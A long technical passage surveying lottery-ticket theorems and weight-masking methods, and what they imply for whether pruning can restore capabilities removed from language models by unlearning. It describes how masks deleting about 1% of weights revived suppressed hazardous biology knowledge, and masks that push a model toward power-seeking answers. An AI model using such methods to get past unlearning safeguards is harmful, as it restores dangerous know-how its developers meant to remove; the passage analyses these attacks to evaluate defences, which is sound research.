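Pensia and colleagues also proved that their width is close to the best possible. A network with m weights has 2^m masks, so masking can produce at most 2^m different networks. A target layer with d² weights, each specified to accuracy ε, has roughly (1/ε)^(d²) noticeably different versions. For every version to have its own mask, m must be at least about d² · log₂(1/ε). This lower bound holds for any distribution of the random weights, but it matches the upper bound only for networks with a fixed number of layers.

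By the same count, a mask must encode nearly seven bits for each target weight at an accuracy of 0.01, about as many as it would take to write that weight down. The random weights were chosen without regard to the task, so all the information about the task is in the mask. Anyone who builds a capability by masking random weights must already have that information, either from a network that has the capability or from data about the task.

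The experiments that follow the proofs most closely computed the mask from the target network's weights. Pensia and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy, then replaced each of its 397,000 weights with a sum of random numbers chosen from about 21 candidates. The copy was equally accurate. It used 3.7 million random numbers, about nine per weight, presumably those the solver selected. Choosing the numbers took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale needed only about 33 minutes on an ordinary processor to solve the sums for a target with 25 million 8-bit weights, the size of the image-recognition network ResNet-50.

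Such speed is of little use to someone who lacks the capability, because it depends on having the target's weights, and anyone who has those can already run the target. Without the weights, finding a good mask is much harder. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient method can always find the best mask, because it would also solve the problem of fitting a small neural network to data, which is hard in the worst case. Ordinary training is also hard in the worst case but usually works, so mask search may work well in practice too.

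### Attention

These theorems leave out attention, and Otsuka and colleagues extended the argument to it. In each attention head, one matrix turns a word's representation x into its query and another turns it into its key. The match between words i and j is

xᵢ · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · xⱼᵀ / √k,

where k is the length of the queries and keys. The mask seems to face the earlier obstacle again, because pruning one random matrix cannot approximate an arbitrary query matrix, or an arbitrary key matrix.

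Otsuka and colleagues noticed that only the product of the target's query and key matrices affects how well a query matches a key, so they merge the two into one matrix for the mask to reproduce. The random head's own query and key matrices can serve as the two random layers that stand in for this target matrix. The same works for the value matrix and the output matrix that follows it, so the random attention mechanism needs no extra layers, only longer queries, keys and values.

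For H heads, inputs of dimension d₁ and outputs of dimension d₂, the condition on the length of the random queries and keys is

n_K ≥ C · d₁ · log(8Hα³d₁^(3/2)/ε),

and the condition on the random values is

n_V ≥ C · d₁ · log(2Hα·d₁·√d₂/ε),

where α reflects the size of the inputs and is at least √d₁ and √d₂. With probability at least 1 − ε, some mask then brings the random attention mechanism within ε of the target. The target's matrices must have spectral norms of at most 1.

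The random weights are uniform, between −1 and 1 for values and outputs and between −n_K^(1/4) and n_K^(1/4) for queries and keys, where n_K is the key length. Attention divides each query-key dot product by the square root of n_K, and the wider range cancels that division.

The proof also has to show that small errors in the match scores stay small when attention compares thousands of words. If every score is off by at most 0.01, each word's share of the attention changes by at most about 2%, however many words there are. Otsuka and colleagues used this to obtain an error bound that does not depend on the length of the text, whereas a simple bound would grow with it.

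They tested the theorem on a small task, estimating how fast a point moves around a circle. They used a single head and found the masks by solving the subset sums. Averaged over 100 random networks, the error fell roughly as 0.8 · e^(−0.06·n_K), so it shrank tenfold for about every 38 added dimensions. The error stayed bounded as the sequences grew longer.

A second theorem covers whole transformers, but only without normalisation layers. These layers rescale the numbers passing through the network to a standard size, and nearly all language models in use have them. Otsuka and colleagues do not say why they left them out. Normalisation may be difficult to handle because it divides by the size of the current activations, which enlarges errors when those activations are small. The width the theorem requires can also grow with the square of the number of blocks, because the logarithm contains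 terms raised to powers that grow with that square.

Experiments suggest that masks can work in less favourable conditions than the proofs assume. Otsuka and colleagues searched for masks in three random versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that does have normalisation layers. When they multiplied the query and key weights by about 2.8, the factor from their theorem, the masked networks predicted text better and came closer to trained models. The best factor in their tests was near this value.

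GPT-2 falls far short of the theorem's conditions. The small version has 768-dimensional inputs and 12 heads, each with queries and keys of length 64. With α at its minimum and an error of 0.01, the theorem requires a length of about 22,000 times C, so it cannot explain why these masks worked. It gives a size sufficient to copy any attention mechanism almost perfectly, and a much smaller size is enough to predict text reasonably well.

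### Removing whole neurons

In all these proofs, the mask can delete individual weights. Many practical masks, including those Jain and colleagues used on the letter-counting networks, can delete only whole neurons with all their connections, which is much more restrictive.

Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, compare deleting neurons with deleting individual weights when the target is a single ReLU neuron with d inputs and no bias, which is about the simplest target possible. They start from a random network with one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. If the outgoing weights all equal 1, then for at least one target neuron, the hidden layer almost certainly needs at least about d/ε neurons for deleting neurons to approximate the target to within a small multiple of ε. (For extremely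 small ε, the limit is instead exponential in d.) If the outgoing weights are also random and normally distributed, the lower bound is about √d · log(d)/ε. Pensia and colleagues showed that about d · log(d/ε) neurons are enough when individual weights can be deleted.

For a target with 100 inputs, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the lower bound for deleting neurons a hundred times larger, but raises the number sufficient for deleting weights by only 50%. In a deep network, each part must be far more accurate than the whole, so a requirement proportional to 1/ε quickly becomes prohibitively large.

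The proof for outgoing weights of 1 depends on where neurons switch on. If one input varies while the others stay fixed, a ReLU neuron's output is flat up to some point and then changes at a constant rate, so its graph has a kink. To match the target, the neurons the mask keeps must together have a kink very close to the target's and no noticeable kink elsewhere. Each extra neuron adds a kink, which another neuron would have to cancel with one in almost the same place. A random kink falls within a given interval of width ε with probability about ε, so suitable neurons are rare. Ferré and colleagues check this along many separate pairs of inputs, and a good mask must succeed on all of them at once.

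A mask on individual weights avoids the problem by leaving each hidden neuron connected to only one input. With no bias, every neuron's kink is then at zero, and the positive and negative groups combine into a straight line. The ReLU after the two layers produces the target's kink. The network that Ferré and colleagues prune has no final ReLU, so the comparison between the two kinds of mask is not exact.

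Deleting somewhat larger groups of weights can restore the logarithmic dependence on accuracy. *Polynomially Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale, 2023) studies convolutional networks, which process images with small filters. Its masks remove whole filters and contiguous blocks of weights. In the first of every two layers, removing these blocks leaves each remaining filter connected to only one input channel. The random weights are independent and normally distributed. The required width grows with the square of log(1/ε) and with the fifth powers of the filter's area and the number of output channels. For a layer of 64 three-by-three filters, the product of those fifth powers is about 6 × 10¹³. The theorem shows that coarse masks can work in principle, in networks much larger than any that exist.

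Masks on whole neurons can still fit a finite list of inputs and answers. Malach and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, deleting neurons is about as powerful as training only the last layer. If the hidden layer is wide enough, a mask on neurons can fit any such list, apart from one overall rescaling of the output. Yes-or-no answers don't need the rescaling. The proof assumes that the inputs are sufficiently distinct, that incoming weights are drawn uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, and that outgoing weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The required width grows with the length of the list. A mask on neurons could therefore memorise the answers to a test without computing anything that works on new questions.

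A mask that deletes only a few neurons, like those that revived counting in the letter-counting networks, contains too little information to build much. For example, choosing 15 neurons out of 10,000 conveys about 160 bits, enough to specify only about two dozen weights at seven bits each.

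## What the theorems imply for an edited language model

The theorems on random networks suggest a simple argument against every unlearning method. A large enough random network contains a close copy of any smaller network. Some smaller network can give the answers that the developer wanted the model to forget. An unlearned language model is a very large network, so some mask should make it give those answers, whatever the edit did to its weights.

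If this were right, no edit could ever remove a capability, but the theorems do not cover language models as they are, because of the models' size, training and design. Better theorems might close some of these gaps, but a more basic problem would remain, because the argument does not depend on the model ever having had the capability.

### How large a target seven billion weights could cover

The condition for a single layer, in the form that Otsuka and colleagues give it, allows a rough estimate. Take a target layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical width for a model of seven billion weights, and an error of 0.01. The random network then needs a hidden layer of

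n ≥ C · 4,096 · ln(2 · 4,096² / 0.01) ≈ C · 89,800 neurons.

Each of these neurons has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights. If C is 1, there are about 44 random weights per target weight, so seven billion random weights would cover a target of about 160 million weights.

This is only an illustration, because the theorem establishes only that C is some positive constant. If C were 10, the target would shrink to 16 million weights. Accuracy matters much less, since splitting the permitted error of 0.01 evenly over 32 layers raises the requirement from 44 random weights to 51.

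The weights also have to be arranged in wide enough layers. The estimate requires a hidden layer 22 times as wide as the input, but a transformer's feed-forward layers are usually only about four times as wide. With 4,096 inputs, 16,384 hidden neurons and C still at 1, the theorem guarantees a copy only if the layer being copied has at most about 870 inputs and outputs.

The theorem does not support the argument that a mask can recover the original model, because that model is as large as the unlearned one and the theorem does not cover targets of equal size. No better proof could cover all such targets. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, restate the lower bound of Pensia and colleagues as a requirement of about 5.6 bits of mask for each target weight at an error of 0.01. A mask has one bit per weight, so masking a network of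 seven billion weights cannot cover all targets of more than about 1.2 billion. The proof is about single layers, so this figure is only a guide for a whole language model.

A mask could still reach one particular target of full size, and the original model is a promising candidate because the edited model is nearly a copy of it. But success for this reason would depend on how little the edit had changed. It would be a case of uncovering, and the theorems would not explain it.

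An attacker needs only the removed capability, and 160 million weights may be enough for that. But the theorem's mask uses the whole network to build the target, so the result can do only what the target does. The masks that Łucki and colleagues found in unlearned models deleted between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights and left general knowledge almost intact. The mask in the proofs cuts each hidden neuron off from all its inputs but one, which deletes nearly all the weights in the first of every two layers. When a layer has as many outputs as inputs, that is already half of all the weights. The masks found in unlearned models therefore did not follow the construction in the theorems.

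### Trained weights and real transformers

The theorems require independent random weights, but not a particular distribution. A histogram of trained weights might well contain the uniform component that Pensia and colleagues' proof needs. Independence is harder to satisfy, because training adjusts each weight based on the others.

Subset sums fill a range evenly because each new number shifts all the earlier sums by an unrelated amount. Ten independent random weights almost certainly give 1,024 different sums, one for each subset, while ten weights that all equal 0.1 give only 11. If every weight in a ReLU network were positive, no mask could make an output fall when an input rises. Trained language models are much less regular than these examples, and their weights may be varied enough for subset sums to work well, but the theorems do not show that they are.

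The nearest result for weights that have moved comes from Xiong, Liao and Kyrillidis (2022), in *Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with ε-perturbation*. They let each random weight in half of the layers shift by up to a fixed amount τ before the mask applies, and ask how many weights the network then needs. One of the two terms in their bound is proportional to

log(1/η) / log(5/4 + τ/2),

where η is the permitted error. Allowing shifts of up to 0.5 reduces this term by about 45%. In their experiments they used training to find the shifts, and networks with more freedom to shift were more accurate after pruning.

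In the theorem, whoever picks the mask also picks the shifts to suit the target. The result therefore does not carry over directly to a mask-only adversary, who has to accept the shifts that training has already made. Pretraining probably moved the weights in a helpful direction, but unlearning then moved them in a direction meant to remove the capability. Xiong and colleagues themselves write that strong-ticket theory hardly applies once training has changed the weights.

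A random network keeps most of its guarantee if an edit changes its weights only slightly. If a target weight is the sum of ten random weights, and each of the ten changes by at most 0.001, the sum changes by at most 0.01. In a deep network, the changes must be very small for this to hold. For the target with ten layers of 100 neurons in the earlier example, each weight had to be accurate to about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and pretraining moves weights much further than that.

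The design of language models also makes the theorems harder to apply. The theorem for whole transformers leaves out their normalisation layers. Most of the proofs also require the random network to be twice as deep as the target, so 32 random layers would yield a target of only 16 layers.

Only the attention part of the transformer avoids the doubling. In the theorem of Otsuka and colleagues, each random block has a feed-forward part with two layers of weights, while the feed-forward part of the target block is a single matrix. They can extend the result to targets with deeper feed-forward parts, but only by making the random network deeper still. Real language models have at least two layers of weights in each feed-forward part, so even a randomly initialised one would not be guaranteed to contain a smaller model of the same design.

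The theorems do not show whether a mask can build a capability in a trained transformer, so that question needs experiments. A mask may still work on a model that does not meet the theorem's conditions. Masks worked reasonably well on random versions of GPT-2, even though those networks were far outside the conditions.

### The difficulty of finding the mask

Even if a good mask exists, the adversary must find it among 2^N candidates. Natale and colleagues call it an open question how to find strong tickets reliably. They add that existing search methods often do well in practice, though nobody has proved that they are guaranteed to.

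The hardness result of Malach and colleagues, which holds even for random three-layer networks, rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to find the best mask for every data distribution. It does not rule out finding a good enough mask for one model and one subject, which is all an adversary needs. If a mask restores two-thirds of the lost score, the developer's attempt to remove the capability has seriously failed, even if the mask is far from the best one.

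The subset-sum step is also hard in general, but it is manageable at the size needed here. Kumar and Natale point out that the version with whole numbers is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast on every instance. With 21 candidates for each target weight, though, there are only about two million subsets, and a computer can check them all quickly. The adversary's main obstacle is not knowing the target weights.

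Hardness results also exist for given networks, which need not be random. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour. Finding a circuit by keeping or deleting each connection is close to what a mask-only adversary does. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) summarises their result as showing that the search is intractable, and mentions the many approximate methods researchers use instead. The success of pruning on unlearned models shows that approximate methods can be good enough.

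*Plant 'n' Seek* (2021) tests whether pruning methods can find known tickets hidden in random networks. Natale and colleagues take its results as evidence that sparse tickets usually exist for common tasks and that failures to find them are due to the algorithms.

*Double-Scoring* compares several methods for choosing a mask on small random networks that sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. Optimising the mask by repeated trial on the data gave 77.7% accuracy with 90% of the weights deleted, and an improved version gave 82.7% with 81% deleted. Masks chosen by SNIP scored 9.5%, no better than guessing.

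Łucki and colleagues also used SNIP to recover 70% of the biology knowledge that RMU had hidden. SNIP ranks the weights without repeated search, and on random weights that was not enough to build even a crude classifier of clothes. Its success on the unlearned model therefore suggests that the knowledge was still there, although the comparison is loose because the clothing masks kept 10% of the weights and the biology masks kept 99%.

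### How much information a mask can carry

A mask over N weights carries at most N bits. If it removes a share p of the weights, the limit is lower, because there are fewer masks of that kind. It is

N · H(p), where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) use this limit to explain why it is hard to prune a network effectively before training it. They treat a mask learned from data as a set of yes-or-no parameters. They count a pruned network's effective parameters by adding the information that the mask holds about the data to the number of remaining weights. A mask chosen after training can hold a lot of this information, but one chosen before training holds little, so the network's effective parameter count is close to the number of remaining weights.

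Natale and colleagues build the same entropy term into a lower bound on the size of the random network. If masks that keep k of its n weights are to approximate every linear layer in a certain class with d inputs and d outputs, then n must be at least

(d²/2) · log₂(k/ε) / H(k/n).

The bound holds for masks that keep up to about 84% of the weights. The masks on unlearned models kept more than 97%, so the bound does not cover them and we have to use the plain count instead.

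The mask that Łucki and colleagues used against RMU removed 0.9% of about seven billion weights. The binary entropy H(0.009) is about 0.074 bits per weight, so such a mask can carry up to 5 × 10⁸ bits, or about 65 megabytes. At two bits per answer, the answer key to the 1,273 biology questions takes about 2,500 bits, roughly 1/200,000 of that capacity. Masks that delete fewer than a hundred weights already outnumber the possible answer keys.

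The pruned model did not even need the full key, since it got only 54% of the questions right. Information theory gives the least information that a model with no knowledge would need to reach that score. With four equally likely options, it is

2 − H(0.46) − 0.46 · log₂ 3 ≈ 0.28 bits

per question, or about 350 bits in all. The size of the mask therefore cannot rule out that it supplied the answers. Everything depends on the data and the search behind the mask, and a mask computed from text without the answers has no way to encode them. This is why the masks that Dang and colleagues computed from cybersecurity text, and which nevertheless brought back biology, are better evidence than any count of bits.

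The count does help when a mask is very small. Suppose that deleting ten weights raised a model from guessing to 64% on the biology questions. Choosing ten weights out of seven billion conveys about 305 bits, but a score of 64% requires at least 620, so the remaining weights would have to supply the difference. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a related idea for ordinary training. It measures how many bits of information about a task a model stores during training, and uses this to distinguish eliciting an existing ability from teaching a new one, which takes more information.

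A mask can carry less information than the weights hold. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on invented facts and found that they store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with seven billion weights holds 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and measured about 3.6 bits per weight.

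These figures depend on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits for its small transformers on random labels.

If a model can hold about two bits per weight, a mask over all the weights could carry at most half of what the model can hold, and a mask that removes 0.9% of them could carry about 4%. The real shares are probably smaller, because one bit per weight is the theoretical limit for masks, while the capacity estimates measure what training achieved. Morris and colleagues measured 3.5 bits per weight in models that use 16 bits of memory for each weight, well below the 16-bit limit. If mask searches fall short of their limit by a similar factor, a mask stores well under half a bit per weight. That would be too little to rewrite everything a model knows, but far more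 than an answer key requires.

The strong-ticket theorems imply that a mask can produce a capability even when the network under it contains no knowledge. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, show something similar for adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. An adapter on a pretrained model stored 2.96 bits of random text per trainable weight, and one on a random model stored 3.23, when both could also adjust the overall scale of the model's output. Without that adjustment, the adapter on the random model stored only 0.71 bits per weight, so the frozen model can limit storage even though it does not have to contribute any knowledge. These figures do not carry over to masks, which only delete weights, whereas adapters add them.

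### Networks that never had the capability

Suppose mathematicians proved that any network of seven billion weights contains a subnetwork with the forgotten capability. The theorem would apply to the unlearned model, but also to a model trained only on the retain set and to a network with random weights, neither of which ever held the hazardous knowledge. The existence of a mask that produces the capability would therefore be no evidence that the unlearned model still held it.

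The same theorem would also imply that the network contains many other subnetworks, including one that answers all 1,273 biology questions wrongly. There are about 10^766 ways to answer the questions, and a network that contained every small target would contain a subnetwork for each. Nothing in the weights would distinguish the correct one, so anyone selecting it would need to get the answers from another source.

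If a network is large enough for the theorems to apply, some mask can produce the removed capability even in a model that never saw the removed data. A developer therefore cannot sensibly promise that no mask will bring the capability back after an edit. The developer can still claim that recovering the capability from the edited model takes as much data and searching as building it in a model that never had it. This claim is probably false for RMU, since masks based on a simple ranking of the weights recovered most of what it had hidden.

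## Learning a mask over frozen weights

The masks that recovered knowledge from unlearned models came from ranking the weights once and deleting those past a cut-off. A more patient adversary could instead train the mask, leaving the weights frozen and using a search much like ordinary training to choose which ones to keep. Researchers have used such searches to turn networks with random weights into fairly accurate image classifiers and to adapt language models to new tasks.

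### Scores and a cut-off

Training adjusts values in small steps, but a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. The usual solution is to give each weight a score, which can change by any amount, and keep the weights with the highest scores. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, edge-popup, which keeps a fixed share of the weights in each layer, such as the top 30%.

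Each step begins with a forward pass, which computes the output and the loss using only the kept weights. A backward pass then works out how to change the scores. The cut-off causes trouble here, because nudging a score slightly almost never changes which weights are above it. The true gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and no score would ever move. Edge-popup gets around this by computing the gradient as if there were no cut-off and each weight were simply multiplied by its score, a trick known as the straight-through estimator. The score s of a weight w changes by the rule

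s ← s − α · w · z · ∂L/∂I,

where z is the output of the neuron that the weight comes from, I is the total input to the neuron it leads to, L is the loss and α is the learning rate.

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, each equal to 1, and the mask may keep two of its three weights. The target output is 1.4, and the loss is half the squared error. The mask initially keeps the weights 0.8 and −0.5, so the output is 0.3. The gradient ∂L/∂I is the output minus the target, or −1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each score changes by 0.11 times its weight.

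| Weight | Score before | Change | Score after | Kept before | Kept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.500 | +0.088 | 0.588 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.5 | 0.450 | −0.055 | 0.395 | Yes | No |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | +0.066 | 0.466 | No | Yes |

The output is now exactly 1.4. The third weight had contributed nothing to the first output, but its score still rose. The rule uses what the weight would have contributed, which allows deleted weights to return.

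Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch of data if the loss is smooth enough. The proof does not account for the effects of large changes, and in this tiny neuron a swap changes the output by 1.1. If the target had been 0.4, the scores would have moved in the same directions but more slowly. The swap would have happened at the fifth step, raised the error from 0.1 to 1.0, and been reversed at the next step. A single swap has a much smaller effect in a layer with thousands of inputs.

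The factor z · ∂L/∂I is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, so the rule subtracts the product w · ∂L/∂w from the score. Jain and colleagues used the same product to find the wrappers in their letter-counting networks, and Łucki and colleagues used its size to prune unlearned models. Both methods rank the weights before deleting any. Edge-popup recomputes the product after every change to the mask and adds up the results, so it can account for how one deletion changes the effect of another.

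### Gates that open by chance

Zhou and colleagues instead turned each weight's learned score into a probability of keeping that weight, and drew a new random mask from these probabilities at every step. Weights that tend to lower the loss when the mask includes them become more likely to be kept. Ramanujan and colleagues objected that in a large network this method will probably never draw the same subnetwork twice, which makes the gradients noisy.

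Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, multiply each weight by a gate that can also be partly open:

gate = max(0, min(1, μ + ε)),

where μ is trainable and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Between 0 and 1 the output changes smoothly with μ, so the loss has a real gradient and the method does not need the straight-through trick. To encourage deletions, they add a penalty proportional to the sum of

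Φ(μ/0.5)

over all the weights, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each term is the probability that a gate is at least slightly open. A gate starts with μ at 0.5, which makes this probability 84%. If training lowers μ to −0.5, the probability falls to 16%.

When the search ends, the noise disappears and the mask keeps every weight whose μ is above zero. A gate with μ at 0.5 lets through half its weight on average during the search but all of it afterwards, so the final masked network can behave differently from the one the search optimised.

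### What masks can build in random networks

Zhou and colleagues reached 86% on handwritten digits without training a mask. They trained a copy of the network, noted which weights ended up large without changing sign, and kept those weights in the untrained network. They also gave all the weights in a layer the same size, leaving only the signs random. With the original random values, the same rule gave 79%.

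Trained masks did better, without changing any remaining weight. They reached 95.3% on the digits and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a test of sorting small photographs into ten classes, compared with 97.7% and 75.4% for the same two networks after ordinary training. Enlarging the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the deleted ones raised the masked scores to 97.8% and 71.7%. A mask-only adversary is not allowed to do this. However, in a ReLU network without biases, enlarging all of a layer's weights by the same factor multiplies every output by that factor and leaves the top answer unchanged, so the enlargement may have helped mainly by making it easier to find a good mask.

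Zhou and colleagues explain these results by describing masking as a kind of training. They found that setting a weight to zero works well when training would have moved it towards zero. A large random network has many such weights, and a good mask sets them to zero.

Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2019 that masking random weights could work on a much harder task, classifying ImageNet's photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Their mask kept 30% of the 69 million random weights in a Wide ResNet-50, or 20.6 million. The masked network classified 73.3% of the test pictures correctly, the same as a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million trained weights. Finding the mask still took a lot of computation, with 100 passes through the data, and training the Wide ResNet-50 itself gave 78.1%.

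The match also depended on the distribution of the random weights. Within each layer, all the weights had the same size and only their signs were random. With normally distributed weights, accuracy fell to 68.0%. Someone attacking a released model can't choose how its weights are distributed.

More recent masks can delete far more weights. On CIFAR-10, Tsayag and Lindenbaum deleted 90.5% of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50 and still reached 88% accuracy. Edge-popup had needed to keep half the weights to do as well. They also masked two random vision transformers. One scored 76% with 90% of its weights deleted. The other scored 80% with half deleted, compared with 87% after ordinary training. They did not test language models.

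A good mask can still be hard to find in a network that contains one. *Double-Scoring* attributes much of the difficulty to edge-popup's requirement that the user choose in advance what share of weights to keep in each layer. Even a three-layer network with 950 weights allows more than 18 million combinations of these shares. On the small networks that classify pictures of clothing, accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% depending on the shares chosen.

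The remedy adds a dummy position for each real weight. Each dummy has a score but a weight of zero, and the mask keeps the top-scoring half of all positions, real and dummy together, so the scores determine how many real weights survive. In a layer with four weights and four dummies, for example, the mask keeps four positions, and anywhere from none to four of them may be real weights. In the sensitivity test for these settings, a version of this method aimed at heavy deletion averaged 80.1%, with a standard deviation across runs of less than 0.2 points.

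The improvement over edge-popup is mostly in reliability. The new method tends to keep more weights, which makes the task easier. In runs where both methods deleted 90% of the weights, it scored 78.0% and edge-popup 77.7%. When the researchers instead cut its finished mask to that level, its accuracy fell to 70.2%, below the 73.9% that edge-popup reached in the same comparison. Edge-popup's results vary widely, so when a trained mask is used to test an unlearned model, one failed search may reflect a poor choice of settings and is weak evidence that no good mask exists.

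### Masks that rival fine-tuning

A mask search has much better weights to choose from in a pretrained language model than in a randomly initialized one. Zhao and colleagues trained masks on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, small language models from 2018 and 2019 that process text but do not hold conversations. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive, labelling parts of speech, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

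"Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models" describes a method that gives each weight a trainable score and keeps the weight if its score is above a fixed threshold. The scores were updated with the straight-through estimator. The masks covered the upper ten of BERT's twelve blocks and left the lower two whole. Training started with 5% of the covered weights deleted. Starting at 95% destroyed too much of the model's knowledge, and starting at 1% also hurt performance, apparently because it left the search too little to adjust. The finished masks deleted too few weights to make the models run faster.

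Training used 2,500 to 113,000 labelled examples, depending on the task. On BERT, the mask came within 0.7 points of fine-tuning, above or below, on all eleven tasks. On DistilBERT, it came within two points. On RoBERTa, the mask was worse than fine-tuning on every task. The gap was at most 1.8 points on ten of them, but on the eleventh, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the mask scored 69.2% and fine-tuning scored 78.2%. That task had the fewest examples, so masks may need more data than fine-tuning does, but this cannot be the whole explanation because BERT's mask matched fine-tuning on the same 2,500 examples.

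The comparison is slightly imperfect because Zhao and colleagues added a layer of random weights on top of each model to produce the answers, then masked that layer too. They never trained these weights, but a mask-only adversary is not allowed to add any. A modern language model already has an output layer that can produce an answer, so an adversary would have less need for an extra one.

The masks generalized beyond their training examples. A BERT model with a mask trained on one set of film reviews classified a different set with 84.8% accuracy, close to the fine-tuned version's 85.3%. Guessing would give 50%. Both versions failed in the same way on tweets.

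Zhao and colleagues also tested models at points along the straight line between the fine-tuned weights and the masked ones. Accuracy stayed nearly constant, which suggests that masking and fine-tuning reached closely related solutions. Different random starts also led to different masks with similar accuracy. Since more than one set of weights can do the task, the positions of the weights that one successful mask keeps are poor evidence of where the model stores the ability.

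These results are the best evidence that a mask can change what a language model does about as much as fine-tuning can. But all three models had broad knowledge of language, and nobody had tried to remove any of it. Most of the tasks involve sorting or labeling text in a new way using existing knowledge, which is different from recalling facts that an edit has suppressed or erased.

### Masks on models that are already fine-tuned

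*Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* tested the approach on larger models, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on mathematics, programming or instruction following until it stopped improving. They then froze the weights and trained a mask on the same data.

The mask deleted 10% of the weights in just four neighbouring layers. In a 32-layer model, this is a little over 1% of the weights across all layers, similar to the share that Łucki and colleagues deleted to revive hazardous knowledge. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. The last two columns give the results of fine-tuning for longer and of applying a random mask to the best fine-tuned model.

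| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Best fine-tuned | Trained mask | Longer fine-tuning | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 15.2% | 46.8% | 47.3% | 45.0% | 38.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B, IF-Eval | 34.3% | 41.2% | 44.1% | 37.8% | 39.4% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, GSM8K | 55.9% | 76.8% | 77.3% | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, IF-Eval | 17.6% | 59.6% | 65.6% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 81.0% | 85.9% | 86.9% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
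| Qwen3-14B, IF-Eval | 45.2% | 70.3% | 76.8% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

Across four models and six tests, the trained mask beat the best fine-tuned model every time, by 0.5 to 6.5 points. Longer fine-tuning nearly always made the models worse, because they began to overfit. The random masks also lowered the scores, so the improvement depended on which weights the search deleted.

Many of the individual gains are small. Half a point on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, is about seven problems, and LLaMA2-7B's gain of 2.4 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, is only four. The researchers also chose the four layers separately for each model and subject, after trials with a tenth of the data. If they scored those trials on the same tests, this selection would have raised the results slightly. The gains of six points or more on IF-Eval are harder to dismiss.

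Results also depended on where the mask was applied and how much it deleted. Masking groups of four layers worked better than masking groups of eight, and masking 16 layers at once reduced performance considerably. Deleting 10% worked well for some of the programming tests, while deleting less was better for following instructions.

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in these experiments. It raised LLaMA2-7B's score on GSM8K by 31.6 points, and the mask added another 0.5. The researchers did not use the mask in place of fine-tuning, so the results do not show that masks alone could adapt models of this size the way they adapted BERT.

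The starting point resembles an unlearned model in one respect, since fine-tuning had already changed the weights. Deleting about 1% of them improved the model, which suggests that some weights were interfering with the task. A suppressor left by an unlearning edit would be a stronger case of such interference. But the gains could equally come from the mask continuing the training with less overfitting, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

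### Personas from activation statistics

A mask can also change a model's behaviour without any training. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for masks that give a model a persona, meaning a consistent character or set of attitudes. It scores the model's weights on text written in the persona's style, using the Wanda rule, which favours large weights with large inputs. For each neuron, the mask keeps the incoming weights with the highest scores.

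For opposite personas, such as seeking and rejecting power, the researchers developed a variant that gives a high score to weights whose inputs are much larger on one of two sets of text than on the other. None of these methods computes a gradient, and they report that making a mask takes minutes.

They typically used a few hundred to a few thousand examples for each persona, but far fewer still had some effect. On questions about how the characters in *Sherlock* would respond, a mask made from five examples scored 39.7%, one made from 20 scored 46.8%, and one made from 100 scored 50.8%.

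Ye and colleagues tested these masks on the sixteen personality types of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, deleting between 20% and 80% of the model's weights. The Wanda rule succeeded in 69% of cases with 40% of the weights deleted, but in only 44% with 60% deleted. A second rule, which also takes account of how much each input varies, did best with 60% deleted, succeeding in 75% of cases.

Fine-tuning still outperformed masking on the tests that allow a comparison. Llama-3-8B chose the power-seeking answer 60.5% of the time with the best mask, 45.5% with an instruction in the prompt and 69.5% after fine-tuning. On wealth-seeking, the three scores were 69.5%, 47.5% and 71.5%. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so the mask's effect on power-seeking was modest.

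Only a small part of each mask seems to have been specific to its persona. The masks for introverts and extroverts differed by about 1.3% on average, so most of their deletions were the same. The masks for judging and perceiving differed by less than 0.8%, and attempts to shift the model between the two often failed.

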